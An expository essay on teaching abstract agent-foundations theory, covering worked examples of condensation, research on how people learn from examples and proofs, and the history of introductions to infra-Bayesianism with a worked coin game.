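The theory doesn't imply that condensation favours sparse autoencoders for stories or principal component analysis for repeated words, though these experiments could give that impression. The theory supplies the score, the requirement that one can rebuild the observed variables, and the agreement theorem, while the explainer's author chose nearly everything else.

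Eisenstat's definition applies to any observed variables, and the author's choice to use words at fixed positions greatly affects the results. Story openings have a lot in common from one position to the next, because so many begin "once upon a time". Random twelve-token passages from the web were one of the three cases where no method found anything. Real text has no shared concepts that line up with position in a random window, but the author warned against concluding that it has none at all. Grammatical phrases might have been a better choice of variable, but nobody has tried them.

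The author also chose correlation as the rule for scope, and justified it mainly by saying that it worked on the small example. The author also chose the yes/no thresholds, the number of features to keep and how to weight different queries in the total. The author counted about a dozen such decisions and did not defend all of them as principled. An early version with a fixed threshold gave misleading comparisons for a while. When the author varied the settings, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the size of the differences did not always.

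The explainer uses "concept" for a piece of information and treats its scope separately, whereas in the paper a concept is the two together. The author points this out in a note, but a reader who misses the note will misread the paper's theorems.

The largest gap is that the experiments did not test the agreement theorem, which is the reason to be interested in condensation. They showed that the score ranks methods sensibly, but not whether two good arrangements of the same data contain the same concepts. The author suggested testing this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best features agree, but left it for a possible follow-up. No such test seems to have appeared since, and later work on condensation has been mostly mathematical.

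### Small cases that exposed problems

Researchers working on the theory also use small cases to find where the definitions fail. A commenter on Demski's post took a set of variables and added one that never changes. The new variable adds no information, so the original and enlarged sets should count as equivalent, but under the paper's definition they do not, because they have different numbers of variables. The example revealed a flaw in the definition that is probably easy to fix.

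Demski mentioned that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible but left out the details. Three bits are enough to show why. Let the first two be fair coin tosses, and let the third be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these bits are independent, so no two have anything in common to put in a shared file. Storing each bit in its own file takes 3 bits, but all three together contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third. Putting everything in one file reduces the total to 2 bits, but then looking up any single bit means reading 2 bits instead of 1.

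The three-word example hides a difficulty because any single word reveals the topic, whereas most latent variables are harder to infer. Imagine a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Recording which side the coin favours takes 1 bit, and each toss after that takes about 0.47 bits. A query about $k$ tosses therefore takes $1 + 0.47k$ bits, compared with $k$ bits if the bias is ignored. Recording the bias takes more bits for one toss (1.47 against 1), slightly fewer for two (1.94 against 2), and far fewer for ten (5.7 against 10). The excess over the minimum average number of bits needed to encode the tosses equals the uncertainty about the bias that remains after seeing them. It falls from 0.47 bits for one toss to 0.26 for two and 0.14 for three, but never reaches zero.

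Eisenstat's more recent *Research directions in condensation* defines "almost perfect" condensation, which requires roughly that one can recover a latent from any large enough group of the observations it contributes to. His example is a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two dice and the latents are the biases. He calls for less artificial examples. Another of his cases shows a weakness in the definition. The latent is the rough shape of a coloured region, and each observation is the colour of one point. Ten points close together reveal less about the shape than ten scattered ones, so the number of observations is a poor measure of how informative a group is. He therefore proposes a more general definition in which the researcher specifies which groups are informative enough. He admits that it is more opaque and "would be easier to understand if we had appropriate examples".

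He also noted that almost perfect condensation had no clear connection to the original scores. A participant in Iliad's fellowship has since proved part of a connection. Low conditioned scores imply the new conditions, except for the limit on the number of latents. The converse needs a stronger assumption about recovering the latents.

The version of the theory that deals with particular strings of text, which Demski's notebooks illustrate, has its own problem. Jeremy Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* explains it with a random string of ones and zeros in which 70% are ones. Ideally, one latent would record the 70% and each of the others would record a single digit. A string of 1,000 such digits has an entropy of about 881 bits, so knowing the 70% should save about 119 bits. But each digit needs its own file, and no file can be shorter than one bit, so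 the digits still take 1,000 bits and the shared latent saves nothing. The digits have to be grouped together to get the saving, which makes it harder to look up a single one.

Gillen attributes a possible solution to Eisenstat. The widest latent supplies probabilities for the others, which are then scored by how improbable they are instead of by their length. A one then takes about 0.51 bits and a zero about 1.74, for an average of 0.88. Gillen finds this cleaner in theory but harder to use, because you can no longer easily look at an example and guess which arrangement will score well. The flawed version is much simpler and still gives a sensible answer for an image of two red squares on a black background: a file for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, one for the background and one that ties them together.

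Particular cases can help with proofs too. Another researcher proved the agreement theorem for the string version in two specific arrangements, and found this much easier to follow than the general argument with all its indices. While doing so, the researcher began to suspect that exact matching between latents requires an extra assumption, perhaps that every latent is necessary. A reader who had heard Eisenstat's talks also found this treatment easier to think about. However, the researcher had not worked out the general proof, which the two cases cannot replace.

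### The monad tutorial fallacy

Programmers have had a similar argument for much longer about analogies for monads, a general pattern for combining computations that often baffles newcomers to the programming language Haskell. In January 2009 Brent Yorgey, then a first-year PhD student, described what he called the "monad tutorial fallacy". He imagined a programmer called Joe, who struggles with the details of monads until he understands them, and who then happens to think of them as burritos. Joe believes the analogy is what made him understand, so he writes a tutorial that presents it and leaves out the details he struggled with. His readers end up more confused than before.

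Yorgey had picked burritos because they were obviously ridiculous. Another programmer then wrote a joke post arguing that monads really are like burritos, which spread until some people eventually took it seriously. *Monads are not like burritos* (2025), also by Yorgey, explains why the analogy fails. Many monads have no contents that can be taken out like the filling of a burrito. In Haskell, for example, a command to read a line of text from the keyboard has the type `IO String`, but there is no text inside the command. Monads also have an operation that merges two layers into one, which burritos lack. Given a command that finds out which file to read and then produces a second command to read it, this operation creates a single command that does both.

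*What we talk about when we talk about monads* (2018), an essay in a programming journal, points out that the formal definition of a monad is short and exact but doesn't help anyone understand monads. It argues that metaphors are an important part of understanding them, not just a crutch for bad tutorial writers. Yorgey's position is closer to this than it sounds. He accepts that analogies help if they come with concrete examples and the reader does some work, but he objects to offering the analogy alone.

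The notebooks are a much better analogy than the burritos, because each part of the story corresponds to something in the theory. But the story is misleading in at least one place. Someone who thinks about single coin tosses in terms of notebooks will decide, as in Gillen's example, that the coin's bias is not worth writing down. In the probabilistic theory of Eisenstat's paper, however, the bias is a standard example of a latent variable. Readers discover this mismatch by working through the coin example in both versions, not from the story alone.

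Yorgey's warning also applies to numerical examples. The April explainer's author came to understand condensation by spending what they called an embarrassing amount of time getting it to run on a computer, and a reader who looks over the finished table hasn't done that work. Readers can test their understanding by filing the topic under words 1 and 2, storing word 3 whole, and working out the seven queries before reading on. The excess is again 3 bits, but it now falls on words 1 and 3, words 2 and 3, and all three together.

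## What do experiments on learning show about worked examples?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the three-word table teaches condensation better than the formula alone, but psychologists have run experiments on worked examples in ordinary mathematics for about forty years. They typically give some students solved problems to study, give others the same problems to solve, and then test both groups on new problems.

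### Algebra and working memory

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper described five experiments on manipulating equations. A worked example of solving $(a+b)/c = d$ for $a$ shows the student how to multiply both sides by $c$ to get $a+b=cd$, then subtract $b$ to get $a=cd-b$. Students who studied examples like this finished much faster than students who solved the corresponding problems, and they later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the last experiment, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, students who had studied examples took about half as long on similar problems and made a fifth as many errors.

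These gains did not extend to problems with a different structure. Someone who has studied the example above can solve $(p+q)/r = s$ at once, since only the letters have changed, but may do no better than anyone else on $p(q+r)=s$. In terms of the four grades of use, the examples taught students to compute in familiar cases but did little to help them apply what they had learned. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know algebra as a small set of patterns, each tied to a method, and that general rules may emerge only after much practice on varied problems.

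The usual explanation for the benefit is that working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, has room for only a few items. A beginner solving an equation has to keep track of the equation, the goal and several possible next steps, which leaves little capacity for noticing which kinds of equation call for which steps. A worked example removes the need to search for the next step. Sweller later developed the idea into cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the difficulty inherent in the material from the difficulty added by its presentation. Condensation is inherently difficult because a reader has to think about variables, latents, scopes and queries together. A presentation adds to that difficulty if the reader must also invent some data before the formula means anything.

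*The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that added worked examples to a computer tutor that already supported students as they solved problems. This was a fairer comparison than having students solve problems without help, which critics suspected was the only reason worked examples had looked good. Adding the examples, and gradually leaving more of the steps to the student, reduced the time students needed. In the first experiment, they ended up with about the same skill and understanding as students who used the tutor without examples. This suggests that much of the benefit is speed, which would still matter to a researcher deciding whether to spend a week on forty pages of mathematics.

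*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pools 55 studies, from elementary school to university. On average, the groups with worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than those without. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with examples did better than about 68% of the students without them. Examples helped both when students first met a skill and when they practised it.

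Correct examples alone had larger effects than wrong examples or a mixture of the two. This matters for the condensation explainer because one of its three arrangements, the misfiled topic, is a deliberate mistake. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines results from 42 papers on learning from other people's errors. In that meta-analysis, students learned more from a wrong example when the material explained the error or prompted them to explain it themselves. The misfiled column is therefore probably worth including, mainly because the explainer goes through one of its queries and shows where the wasted bit comes from.

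### When guidance gets in the way

Guidance that beginners need can slow down people who know more. Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003) and explained the effect by the load on working memory. People who already have a method must still read the guidance and reconcile it with what they know, which takes up working memory without helping them.

The largest recent analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, more support improved the performance of students with little prior knowledge by 0.505 standard deviations, but lowered that of students with a lot of prior knowledge by 0.428. This reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

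The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* warns that "expertise" in this research refers to knowledge of a specific task, not to high-level professional expertise. A professor of topology who has never seen an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a novice at infra-Bayesianism, though probably one who learns quickly. Researchers' professional expertise is therefore not a reason to give them only the definitions.

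Students can also develop that kind of expertise quickly. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical data analysis from an introductory text and a computer program. The experimenters gave some students more expertise by adding examples and illustrations to their copies of the text. Half of each group then used the program with explanations, and half used it without. The richer introduction changed which students benefited from the explanations on the test of transfer, which asks students to use what they learned in new situations, but not on the test of what they remembered.

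Readers of an agent foundations post are likely to differ in this way. An information theorist reading about condensation doesn't need to be told that a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, but is as new to scopes as anyone else. Someone who has spent a year on natural latents may be in the opposite position. A teacher can ask questions and adjust, but the writer of a forum post can't, so the practical answer is to make the examples easy to skip and to let readers attempt a case before seeing the solution.

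The experiments tested guidance through a task, so their results may have little bearing on explainers that survey a field's problems, such as *Embedded Agency*.

### Should examples be concrete or abstract?

In 2008, Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler argued in the journal *Science* that concrete examples of mathematical ideas can be harmful. Sloutsky said in Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) that the findings "cast doubt on a long-standing belief in education". A *New York Times* column went further and recommended that teachers concentrate on abstract equations.

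The students in the main experiment were learning a simple structure from algebra, the group with three elements. It is easiest to picture as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where you add as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 3. Then 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1, and adding 0 changes nothing. Any three objects that combine in this pattern form the same group.

Kaminski and colleagues taught the pattern to 18 students with arbitrary symbols and to 20 others with measuring cups that were one third, two thirds or completely full. The cup group had to work out what would be left over after combining cups. Each group learned its version about equally well. Both groups then saw a few examples of a supposed children's game that followed the same pattern with objects such as a vase, and had to work out its rules. The symbol group scored 76% and the cup group 44%.

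De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, objected that the children's game was itself abstract. Its vase and ladybird don't represent quantities, so the final test resembled the symbols more than the cups. They repeated the experiment with 105 Belgian students, but for about half of them they replaced the game with a test about slices of pizza. The symbol group again did better on the game, but the cup group did better on the pizza test.

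About a decade after the original experiment, Trninic, Kapur and Sinha pointed out in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* that the cups were also a poor example of the group. The full cup stood for zero, so one third plus two thirds made a full cup. That matches ordinary fractions in the case where the new arithmetic should look different. Trninic and colleagues replaced the full cup with an empty one, so that one third and two thirds leave nothing. They also changed the cover stories. The original experiment had cast the symbol learners as archaeologists and the cup learners as employees of a detergent company, whereas the new one gave everyone a children's game. They randomly assigned 76 Swiss students to symbols or cups, and every student took three final tests.

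These are the average scores on the final tests in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Final test | Learned with symbols | Learned with cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | Arbitrary objects | 76% | 44% |
| De Bock and colleagues | Arbitrary objects | 75% | 50% |
| De Bock and colleagues | Pizza slices | 73% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Arbitrary objects | 78% | 73% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Tennis balls | 90% | 95% |
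| Trninic and colleagues | Remainders after dividing by 5 | 70% | 78% |

With better cups, the gap on arbitrary objects shrank from 32 percentage points to 5, which could easily be due to chance. The cup group had also learned its own material much better, scoring 95% against 70%. The evidence that cups are better for transfer is weak. When Trninic and colleagues excluded three unusual participants from each group, the difference on tennis balls stopped being statistically significant and the difference on remainders became significant. They also changed the cups and the stories together, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

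The cups are a useful warning for anyone who writes explainers. The original version was mathematically correct, since every combination of cups obeyed the group's rules, but it encouraged students to rely on familiar arithmetic that they needed to set aside. An author who understands a definition well may not notice such a problem, because they no longer rely on the everyday meaning.

Part of the dispute is over what "concrete" and "abstract" mean. *Towards a taxonomy of concreteness and abstraction in mathematics education* (2025) notes that "concrete" can mean familiar, tangible or specific, while "abstract" can mean meaningless, ideal or universal. The measuring cups are familiar and the symbols are not, but they are equally specific, because each is one particular version of the group. So these experiments compare one worked example with another. They are more relevant to Demski's notebooks,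 which are familiar objects standing for mathematical ones, than to whether to put numbers into a formula at all.

### From cups to symbols in steps

A writer can also use both kinds of example. McNeil and Fyfe (2012), in *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, taught the same three-element group to undergraduates at a selective American university and analysed results from 73 of them. Some students learned only with arbitrary symbols. Others learned with cups, pizza slices and tennis balls. The rest started with the cups, then saw Roman numerals (I for one third, II for two thirds, III for full), and finally saw arbitrary symbols. All the students answered 24 practice questions.

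McNeil and Fyfe tested everyone immediately, a week later and three weeks later. Averaged over the three tests, the students who had moved from cups to symbols scored 22.9 out of 24, against 20.0 for the others, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. The symbol group outscored the concrete group by less on each test: 21.0 to 16.7 immediately, 21.2 to 19.1 after a week and 21.0 to 19.8 after three weeks.

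Kaminski and colleagues had also tried teaching cups and then symbols, but this worked less well than symbols alone. McNeil and Fyfe attributed the different results to how the versions were linked. Kaminski's team had told students that the two systems followed similar rules, but had not shown them which cup corresponded to which symbol. However, the students in the new experiment also saw more varied examples than the concrete group, whose three versions were all about remainders, and this variety alone might explain some of the benefit. Many students also got nearly everything right, which makes it hard to measure differences among the highest scorers, and the test did not cover underlying principles such as why the order of combination makes no difference.

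A later review, *Concreteness fading in mathematics and science instruction* (Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues, 2014), recommended starting with concrete material and moving to the abstract gradually and explicitly. An explanation of condensation would start with "cat, dog, cat". It would then, in the same table, relabel the words as $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ and the topic as a latent with scope {1, 2, 3}, before giving the score for any set of variables. Demski's table explicitly matches the notebooks to the theory's terms, but it goes from the story to the theory in one step.

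### Rewriting proofs

Remainders after division by 3 are much simpler than anything in agent foundations. University proofs are closer to it, because the reader has to follow an argument as well as a rule. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reviewed three ways of rewriting proofs to make them easier to understand and found the results disappointing.

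A structured proof, which the mathematician Uri Leron proposed in 1983, gives the main idea and overall plan at the top level and fills in the details at lower levels. Fuller and colleagues (2011) found that students who read structured proofs summarised the key ideas better than students who read ordinary ones. They did slightly worse on other aspects of comprehension, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A slight drop would make sense, because putting the outline first separates some claims from the reasons for them.

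A generic proof makes a general argument using one representative case. For example, 7 + 5 is even because 7 is 2 × 3 + 1 and 5 is 2 × 2 + 1, so the two leftover ones make another pair and the total is 2 × (3 + 2 + 1). The same steps work for any two odd numbers. Tim Rowland used proofs like this with trainee teachers. Some saw that the argument was general and some did not, while others became too willing to generalise from any example. This overgeneralising is the most relevant result for agent foundations, where readers may see only one or two worked cases of a new definition. The three-word example could mislead readers in this way, because it has a perfect condensation and many other data sets do not.

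An e-proof presents the whole proof on a series of computer slides, with boxes and arrows, greyed-out lines and a recorded explanation for each part. It was meant to preserve the extra explanation that a lecturer gives in person. Roy, Alcock and Inglis (2010) gave some students an e-proof and others the plain text for the same amount of time, and the e-proof students remembered less later. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014) adds that the e-proof students did no better than readers of the plain text on the immediate test, and significantly worse on both the immediate and later tests than students who saw the proof in a lecture. Alcock, who had designed the e-proofs, had reason to hope for a better result.

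Roy and colleagues suspected that the recorded explanations gave students less reason to think of their own. Research outside mathematics suggests something similar. A 2010 meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl found that adding explanations to examples has limited benefits and is not necessarily better than helping students explain the examples themselves.

### Explaining a proof to oneself

Hodds and colleagues therefore trained the reader instead of changing the proof. Their booklet taught students to ask, at each line, how it follows from earlier lines, definitions or known results. Suppose a proof says "*n* is odd, so *n*² is odd". A student could explain this by writing *n* as 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, so that *n*² is 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, which is one more than an even number. Repeating the line in other words would not explain it.

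In the first experiment, trained students gave better explanations and scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than untrained students. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of untrained students. In the second, training made students engage more with the proof and shift their attention around it more often. In the third, 15 minutes of independent study with the booklet during a lecture improved comprehension, and the benefit remained on a later test.

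These findings seem to conflict with the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, in which worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to self-explain. One possible reason is that a worked algebra problem usually shows every step, so explaining it may add work without adding much information, whereas a proof routinely leaves out reasons that the reader has to supply. Another is that students who used the booklet were taught how to explain and were not just prompted to do it, and students who explain badly may convince themselves of something false. A third is that the meta-analysis compared different studies, which differed in more than their prompts. The evidence doesn't show which reason is right, but it suggests that an explainer should not put "explain why" after every line.

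A writer can apply this with fairly little work. The e-proofs took a lot of work to make, and students learned no more from them than from the plain text, while a short booklet about how to read helped considerably. For an abstract theory, the equivalent would be a page of advice on what to check while reading the definitions, perhaps followed by one unfinished example.

Explanations written by AI may spare readers too much work in the same way. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version did 48% better during practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Other studies of AI in mathematics education have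 found benefits, harms or no effect, and today's models are far better than GPT-4.

### How mathematicians read unfamiliar work

The students in all these experiments were still learning how to read mathematics. Hodds and colleagues describe how Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eyes of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. Undergraduates spent more time on the algebra and less on the surrounding words, which often state the logic. Mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more, as they would if they were checking how one line follows from another. Weber (2009) found that students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument, and that some were willing to accept one even after finding a flaw in it.

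In *How Do Mathematicians Learn Math?*, Wilkerson-Jerde and Wilensky (2011) asked ten mathematicians and mathematics graduate students to make sense of an unfamiliar proof in geometric topology. The readers tended to refer to definitions when they questioned or explained part of the main idea, and to specific examples when they were trying to understand something they did not yet know. They often combined the two to break the idea into smaller parts. So experienced readers use examples too, and they have to make their own if the text has none.

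Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*. They describe three strategies: relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof, reading it line by line, and breaking it into modules to see how the main parts fit together. The mathematicians used more than strict deduction, and checking a doubtful step on an example could increase a reader's confidence in it.

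Both studies are small, and they describe how people read without testing whether those methods work. They do suggest which findings about students are likely to apply to researchers. Researchers probably need less training in self-explanation than students do, since the eye movements Inglis and Alcock recorded suggest that researchers already do it. They may still benefit from an author's example, because building one for an unfamiliar theory takes time and some prior understanding of it. Relying on authority is harder in agent foundations than in most of mathematics, because so few people have read any given proof.

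### Would the same hold for a new definition?

Almost everyone in these experiments was learning settled material, such as the definition of the three-element group or the theorems in an undergraduate course, so the tests had an answer key. A reader of Eisenstat's paper also has to judge whether the definition captures what people mean by a concept, and none of the tests required that kind of judgement. Of the four grades of use, the experiments measure computing and some fairly easy applying, but not extending or refuting.

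Worked examples could even make that judgement harder. The author will naturally choose a case in which the definition works well, and a reader who becomes fluent with the definition may then trust it more than the evidence warrants. The obvious precaution is to include a case where the definition fails or gives an awkward result, such as the three bits that have no perfect condensation, and to explain what goes wrong.

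McNeil and Fyfe's students also learned under different conditions from researchers. They received five dollars or course credit and had to learn one short lesson, whereas a researcher may need months to learn infra-Bayesianism and can stop at any time. An example may help the researcher mainly by persuading them early on that the effort will be worthwhile. An experiment in which everyone has to finish the lesson can't detect this benefit.

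An experiment could test this directly by giving agent foundations readers a definition with or without a worked example, then asking them to calculate a new case and find one that causes trouble for the definition. The main obstacle would be recruiting enough readers. Each group would need about 70 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.48 standard deviations, the average for worked examples in mathematics. That is twice the number of places at the 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon. Even if everyone there took part, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of nearly a full standard deviation, about as large as the one Hodds and colleagues found in their first experiment. Teaching each reader two theories, one with an example and one without, would require fewer people, provided that the experimenter varied which theory came with the example.

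## Why did infra-Bayesianism have to be explained so many times?

Between January 2021 and December 2025, forum writers, a podcast host and several students produced about a dozen introductions to infra-Bayesianism, the theory of agents whose hypotheses may describe only part of their world. Most were responding to readers who had given up on earlier accounts. Nobody tested those readers, but many said publicly where they had stopped, so this is the best-documented comprehension problem in agent foundations.

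The basic idea of infra-Bayesianism can be stated briefly. A hypothesis can specify part of what happens, such as every second toss of a coin, and leave the rest open. Kosoy explained in a March 2021 interview on AXRP that a single probability distribution can't do this, because it has to give every toss a probability, and an agent can only work with distributions simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy described Bayesian agents as dogmatically certain that the world is that simple. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses the set of all distributions that fit the specified part, so the other tosses may follow a pattern that no computer could produce. It assigns prior probabilities to several such hypotheses and gradually learns which ones hold.

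The first full account, Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), began as a plan for one short post tidying up Kosoy's earlier notes and grew over five months into something much longer. Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas, and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote them up and filled in the proofs. They warned that the sequence "cannot be read in a single sitting", because each new concept builds on the previous ones, and they organised a group reading on a chat server.

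LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists estimated reading times of 82 minutes for the three main posts of August 2020 and another 153 for their proofs. The introduction has 111 points and 62 comments. The first technical post has 41 points and 20 comments, the next has 22 points and 7 comments, and the five proof posts have no comments.

### A coin and two environments

The introduction motivates the mathematics with a small game. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

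Before the toss, the agent has four plans to choose from. It judges each one by the average reward in whichever environment is worse:

| If heads, say | If tails, say | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Now suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates in the obvious way. Both environments gave heads a 50% chance, so it keeps both and compares what each answer would earn from here. "Heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 and 1. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer cares which it gives, although it preferred "tails" before updating. An agent that updates this way acts differently from one that plans ahead,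 a fault called dynamic inconsistency.

The fix is to keep counting the reward from the branch that did not happen. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, that branch is worth 0.5 in COPY (half of 1) and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS (half of 0.5). The totals for COPY and REVERSE HEADS are then 0.5 and 0.75 if the agent says "tails" now, and 1 and 0.25 if it says "heads". The worst case is 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent chooses "tails", as it originally planned.

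If the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails, the unseen branch is worth 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is then 0.25 for answering "heads" and 0 for answering "tails", so the better answer changes to "heads".

The flip shows why no cleverer way of updating a plain set of distributions would help. Once the coin has landed heads, the set is the same whatever the agent would have said on tails, yet the right answer is different. The set simply doesn't contain the information the agent needs. (An agent could avoid the problem by fixing its whole plan in advance and never updating, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP.)

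Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair, which they call an a-measure. One part is the distribution scaled down by $\lambda$, the probability it gave to what the agent has seen. The other is a number $b$, the value from everything the agent did not see. If an action has expected reward $r$ from here on, its value under that pair is

$$\lambda r + b ,$$

and the agent picks the action whose lowest value across the set is highest. An infradistribution, the theory's replacement for a probability distribution, is a set of such pairs that meets some further conditions.

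In the coin game $\lambda$ is 0.5 for both environments, so the game doesn't show why scaling matters. Suppose environment A gave the observation a 50% chance and environment B gave it 1%. One action earns 1 in A and 0.1 in B, and another earns 0.1 in A and 1 in B. Updating each environment separately gives both actions a worst case of 0.1, so A's much better prediction of the observation has no effect. Scaling by $\lambda$ without adding $b$ is worse. The first action is then worth 0.5 in A and 0.001 in B, the second is worth 0.05 in A and 0.01 in B, and the agent picks the second, which is better only in B, the environment that predicted the observation poorly. If the unseen branches would have earned 0.5 on average in both environments, $b$ is 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. Adding $b$ raises the worst cases to 0.496 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, so the agent picks the first,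 which is better in A.

Letting the agent toss its own coin to choose between answers doesn't fix the simple method. In the original game, an agent that always says "tails" on tails and says "heads" on heads with probability $p$ earns $0.5 + 0.5p$ in COPY and $0.75 - 0.5p$ in REVERSE HEADS. The lower of these two is greatest at $p = 0.25$, which guarantees 0.625. The simple method gives $p = 0.5$ after heads, which guarantees only 0.5. Kosoy and Appel don't let their agents randomise privately in any case. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or something else might read it.

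The first post gave readers an example, the coin game, so a missing example can't be the whole reason they gave up. The game shows why the theory needs a strange new object, but not how readers can use that object to set up their own problems, and the technical posts that follow are mostly general definitions and theorems.

### Misreading Murphy

In the sequence, "Murphy" is the name for whatever picks the worst distribution from the set. The name is easy to remember, but it misled some readers. One commenter reasoned that Murphy would surely include a hostile superintelligence, that it would need energy to do harm, and that an infra-Bayesian agent should therefore burn up all the energy it could find. One of the theory's creators answered that Murphy is only a personification of the word "minimum" in a formula, and urged the commenter to write out the equations.

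The equations show that the agent takes the worst case only *within* each hypothesis. Across hypotheses, it takes an ordinary average weighted by the prior. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to a normal gambling game and 5% to "anything could happen, including a meteor that kills me whatever I do". Two bets worth 0.8 and 0.6 in the normal game are then worth 0.76 and 0.57 overall. The first bet is still better, so the meteor doesn't affect the choice.

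The worry about burning energy arises only if the agent has a hypothesis in which burning energy helps. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 in a normal world and 0 in a hostile one, while burning energy is worth 0.3 in the normal world and 0.5 in the hostile one. The agent acts normally as long as it gives the normal world more than about a 42% chance. It is more cautious than an ordinary Bayesian, but much less paranoid than the name Murphy suggests.

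### The first two explainers

The earliest independent explainer, adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), came five months after the sequence. adamShimi thought Kosoy and Appel were very good at conveying intuitions, and attributed the sequence's difficulty to the theory's complexity and to links with earlier research that the posts barely mentioned. The explainer supplies that background, a map of the sequence and one route through it, towards decision problems. It also adds a missing link between two posts by pointing out that the functions in the third return the infradistributions defined in the second.

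The explainer's most useful simplification is to consider only finitely many outcomes. The general theory allows infinitely many, which requires functional analysis, and adamShimi had trouble following that even while going back and forth between Wikipedia pages. With $n$ outcomes, an a-measure is a list of $n + 1$ nonnegative numbers, and a set of a-measures is a shape in ordinary space. The explainer's estimated reading time on LessWrong is under half an hour. adamShimi recommended between two hours and a whole afternoon for anyone who wanted the details.

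The AXRP interview two months later simplified further by staying with plain sets of distributions for as long as possible. With only two outcomes, such a set can be an interval, like "the probability is between 0.3 and 0.45". Kosoy brought in the more general objects only to explain the update rule. One forum reader called the interview the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. The writer of a widely read alignment newsletter had also struggled with the sequence, and said the interview finally made a summary possible.

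That summary started an argument. The newsletter writer asked why the agent should assume the worst, when assuming the best might give the same results if the other definitions were changed to match. Kosoy replied that assuming the worst provides a guarantee. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, then in the long run the agent earns at least the amount guaranteed under that hypothesis. Assuming the best provides nothing similar. The newsletter writer accepted this but still wondered whether caution and accurate description might conflict. A reader who had followed the interview could thus question a basic choice in the theory without working through the measure theory.

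### The job offer

In March 2022, Demski's *[Closed] Job Offering* advertised for someone to help communicate the theory. *Call For Distillers* mentioned the vacancy soon afterwards. Demski thought infra-Bayesianism very promising because it can limit how badly an agent *decides*, which matters more for safety than limiting how badly it predicts, as logical induction does. But several people had told him they had tried to read the existing posts and given up, and he was tempted to call this experience nearly universal.

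Demski, a full-time researcher in the field, had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he was still "not fluent enough to confidently apply the concepts" in his own work when they seemed relevant. On the scale of uptake, he could state the theory and presumably compute with it, but not apply it.

The person hired would need to understand all of the mathematics (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis), explain it well and edit other people's writing. The tasks would probably include writing new accounts from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who then produced something, and the whole reply was "Yes". It is therefore hard to say which of the later explainers, if any, resulted from the advertisement.

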